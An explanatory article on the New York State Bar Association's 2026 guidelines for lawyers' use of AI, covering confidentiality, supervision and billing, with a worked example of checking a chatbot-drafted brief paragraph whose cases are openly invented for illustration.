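The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is 96 pages long, with about ten pages of guidelines followed by a long commentary. The committee on AI and emerging technologies wrote it, and the House of Delegates, the association's governing body, approved it on October 31. According to *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026), the association said the guidelines should help keep "legal decisions" in human hands, reduce bias and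 prevent the unauthorized practice of law.

Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* points out that the guidelines do not amend the ethics code. But they interpret duties that bind lawyers, including competence, confidentiality and supervision, so a lawyer who disregards the guidelines may be violating one of those duties.

Part 161 concerns only papers prepared for a court, but the State Bar's guidelines also cover other work. The State Bar has one guideline on verifying "AI-Assisted Work" and a separate one on candor and accuracy in court submissions, so its advice on checking also applies to contracts and letters to clients.

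Another guideline covers communication, disclosure and consent. Part 161's policy against disclosure concerns what a lawyer tells the court and doesn't affect what the lawyer owes a client. In April 2024, a New York State Bar Association task force had already advised lawyers to tell clients when they use AI tools in their cases. The case for telling clients is stronger than the case for telling judges because the client's money and secrets are at stake.

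Two guidelines address confidentiality, which Part 161 doesn't mention. A lawyer who pastes a client's medical history into a public chatbot to write a brief may have done wrong even if every citation in the brief is correct. In his NYSBA article, Lebovits warns that this might breach confidentiality even if no court finds that the client has lost legal privilege over the information. The risk depends on the tool's terms, settings and safeguards.

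Five guidelines cover supervision. Four deal separately with firm managers, direct supervisors, junior lawyers, and AI systems that can act on their own. The fifth groups nonlawyer staff, outside vendors and automated systems together, much as some lawyers already treated AI like a human assistant.

The State Bar also tells lawyers not to bill clients for time that AI saved or time spent learning a new AI tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Lebovits gives the example of a document that takes one hour with AI and three without. At $400 an hour, the lawyer may charge $400, not $1,200. If the lawyer spends another hour checking the document, the lawyer may bill for that too, for a total of $800.

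Under this arrangement, lawyers who bill by the hour have little financial reason to skip the check. A lawyer on a flat fee has more reason to skip it, because they earn the same either way. Lawyers can't bill for learning to use the tools, so they bear the cost of much of the education the committee relies on.

### Checking a paragraph with three authorities

Lebovits recommends a "cite and substance" review, a routine familiar to editors of law journals. The editor confirms that each authority is real, current, correctly cited and relevant, and that each quotation is exact. Suppose a tenant's lawyer in Brooklyn asks a chatbot to draft part of a brief about a broken boiler and gets this paragraph:

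> A landlord who knows that an apartment has no heat must restore it within a day. *Alder v. Quince Holdings* (2d Dept 2021). The tenant "need not give written notice" before seeking a rent reduction. *Birch v. Marrowby Estates* (2d Dept 2018). The tenant may also recover the cost of electric heaters. *Cedar v. Lantern Court* (2d Dept 2015).

All three authorities and the law attributed to them are invented for illustration. Within the example, *Birch* and *Cedar* are real decisions of the Second Department, which covers Brooklyn, and the chatbot made up *Alder*. A real brief would also give volume and page numbers.

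The lawyer first looks up each case in a legal database, by citation and by name. The citation for *Alder* leads to a divorce appeal between other people, and a search for the name finds nothing. A lookup catches invented cases as well as a wrong court or year. Asking the chatbot whether *Alder* is real doesn't verify the case, because a model working from memory can repeat its own invention. The lawyer also shouldn't rely on an answer from an AI assistant inside Westlaw or Lexis without opening the decision. The court system similarly requires its own judges to confirm Copilot Chat's output through research in non-AI sources.

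After deleting *Alder*, the lawyer also has to find a real authority for the sentence about restoring heat "within a day" or take that sentence out. The chatbot may have invented the deadline along with the case.

Next the lawyer reads the cited page of each remaining decision. The page in *Cedar* contains a sentence about recovering the cost of electric heaters, but the paragraph begins "The tenant contends", and the court rejects the tenant's argument on the next page. This step catches a real case cited for a point it doesn't support, provided the lawyer reads far enough to learn whose view the passage describes and who won. The lawyer also checks that the passage comes from the majority opinion, not a dissent, and that the court's decisions carry weight in Brooklyn.

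Then the lawyer compares the quotation with the decision word by word. In *Birch*, the court wrote that a tenant "need not give formal notice," but the chatbot changed "formal" to "written." Under the court's actual wording, the landlord could reply that an email was still necessary. Looking up the case would not have revealed the change, and a lawyer skimming the page might have missed it. Searching the decision for the exact phrase is faster and more reliable.

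Finally, the lawyer uses a service such as KeyCite to check whether *Birch* and *Cedar* are still good law, and finds that the state's highest court reversed *Birch* in 2020. This step catches an ordinary research mistake that lawyers made long before chatbots. It doesn't catch any of the usual kinds of false citation, since a reversed case can be real, accurately quoted and cited for what it held. The lawyer should also read the later decision, because a court may reverse on one issue and leave the relevant part intact. In this example, the reversal covers the rule on notice.

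The lawyer's record of the check might look like this:

| Authority | Found? | Supports the point? | Quotation exact? | Still good law? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alder* | No | – | – | – | Remove; find authority for the deadline or cut the sentence |
| *Birch* | Yes | Only in part | No: "formal", not "written" | No: reversed in 2020 | Remove; research current law on notice |
| *Cedar* | Yes | No: the court rejected this argument | No quotation | Yes | Remove; disclose to the court if it is binding and contrary |

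In the last entry, the chatbot presented *Cedar* as helpful, but the decision goes against the tenant. The ethics code requires a lawyer to tell the court about controlling decisions that hurt the client if the other side hasn't mentioned them, so the lawyer may have to disclose *Cedar*.

The record should also show who did the check, when, and in which database. Any replacement authority goes through the same steps. The person who signs the brief should then compare the record with the final version. That comparison would have caught the false citation that the lawyer in *Ader v. Ader* thought his team had removed.

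If an error remains despite the checks, the record helps the lawyer show a reasonable inquiry under Part 130. Even under the stricter model rule, a judge can decline to impose a penalty. Lebovits mentions an August 2026 decision in which a Manhattan trial court assumed that AI had fabricated one quotation in a lawyer's brief but imposed no sanction.

It also helps to record which tool drafted which passages, since judges such as Maslow require that information. Lawyers who keep such notes won't necessarily have to give them to the other side. In *Assini v. Hayward*, which Lebovits describes in the same NYSBA article, a court gave conditional protection to AI prompts that a self-represented party had written solely to prepare for litigation. A lawyer's checking notes would have a similar claim to protection, although a lawyer who relies on them to avoid a sanction would presumably have to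 show them to the judge.

### Whether checking uses up the time AI saves

Suppose a chatbot cuts the time needed to draft a brief from eight hours to two, and the brief cites 25 authorities. At ten minutes each, checking them takes a little over four hours, so the lawyer still saves almost two hours. At 15 minutes each, checking takes six and a quarter hours, and the whole job takes 15 minutes longer than it would have without AI. If the brief cites only 12 authorities, checking them at the slower rate takes three hours, and the lawyer saves three.

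These figures are made up, but they show why the number of authorities matters. A chatbot can add a dozen citations to a brief in seconds, and the lawyer has to spend time checking each one. Cutting citations the argument doesn't need shortens the check and leaves fewer chances for error.

The objection is weaker than the arithmetic makes it seem, because a lawyer who writes a brief without AI is supposed to read the cases too. Much of the checking is reading that the lawyer would otherwise have done before drafting. AI can still save time on finding cases, organizing the argument and polishing the prose. A lawyer who used to read every case will save less time than one who never did, though the one who never did was already skipping reading that lawyers are supposed to do.

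Looking up a case takes seconds, but reading a long decision closely enough to be sure of its holding can take half an hour. A lawyer short of time will be tempted to only look up the case, which leaves any invented quotations or misread holdings in the brief.

Accounts differ on whether AI saves lawyers time. Participants in the court system's 2024 trial of research products expected to save time overall. Davies (2026) describes the opposite experience in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*. His clients sometimes send him 20 pages of AI research when they have one question. If a client charged in Kansas sends him a Tennessee ruling, he has to read it and work out whether it carries any weight in the client's case, and the client may pay for that time. But his experience may be a poor guide to how lawyers fare when they use AI for their own research, because his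 clients chose the authorities without a lawyer's judgment. Neither account measures how long checking takes.

The risk of careless checking is a more serious objection than cost, because a lawyer can spend hours on a check and still do it badly. Readers used to be able to tell from typing errors or clumsy sentences that a draft needed work, but AI-generated drafts are usually fluent whether or not the law in them is right. Davies notes that someone who finds a cited case on a court's website may feel reassured and never read what the judge wrote. Lebovits cites an August 2026 Canadian study in which judges found self-represented litigants' filings clearer and better organized, but their arguments not much better.

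*Cassata* may be an example of people trusting polished text too readily. Feathers writes in NYSBA that the junior lawyer apparently had AI produce a well-written argument and didn't take the time to confirm it, although the lawyer denied using AI. Cases like this show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since lawyers who check carefully rarely appear in sanctions decisions.

Reading the decision before the chatbot's description of it should help, because the description then doesn't shape what the lawyer sees. It should also help to have a colleague who didn't write the brief do the check. Lebovits also lists warning signs, such as an impossible page number, a case cited without any discussion of its facts, or another state's legal standard presented as New York law. He suggests asking the AI tool to criticize its own argument, which may expose a weak point but can't replace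 reading the cases.

Firms could also measure how well their lawyers check papers by planting errors in practice briefs, much as Liu and colleagues did to test GPT-5, and counting how many the lawyers catch. A firm whose lawyers found only 14 of 20 planted errors would know that its written policy was not enough. The court system could test the committee's guide by giving it to half of a group of volunteer lawyers and comparing how many planted errors each half caught.
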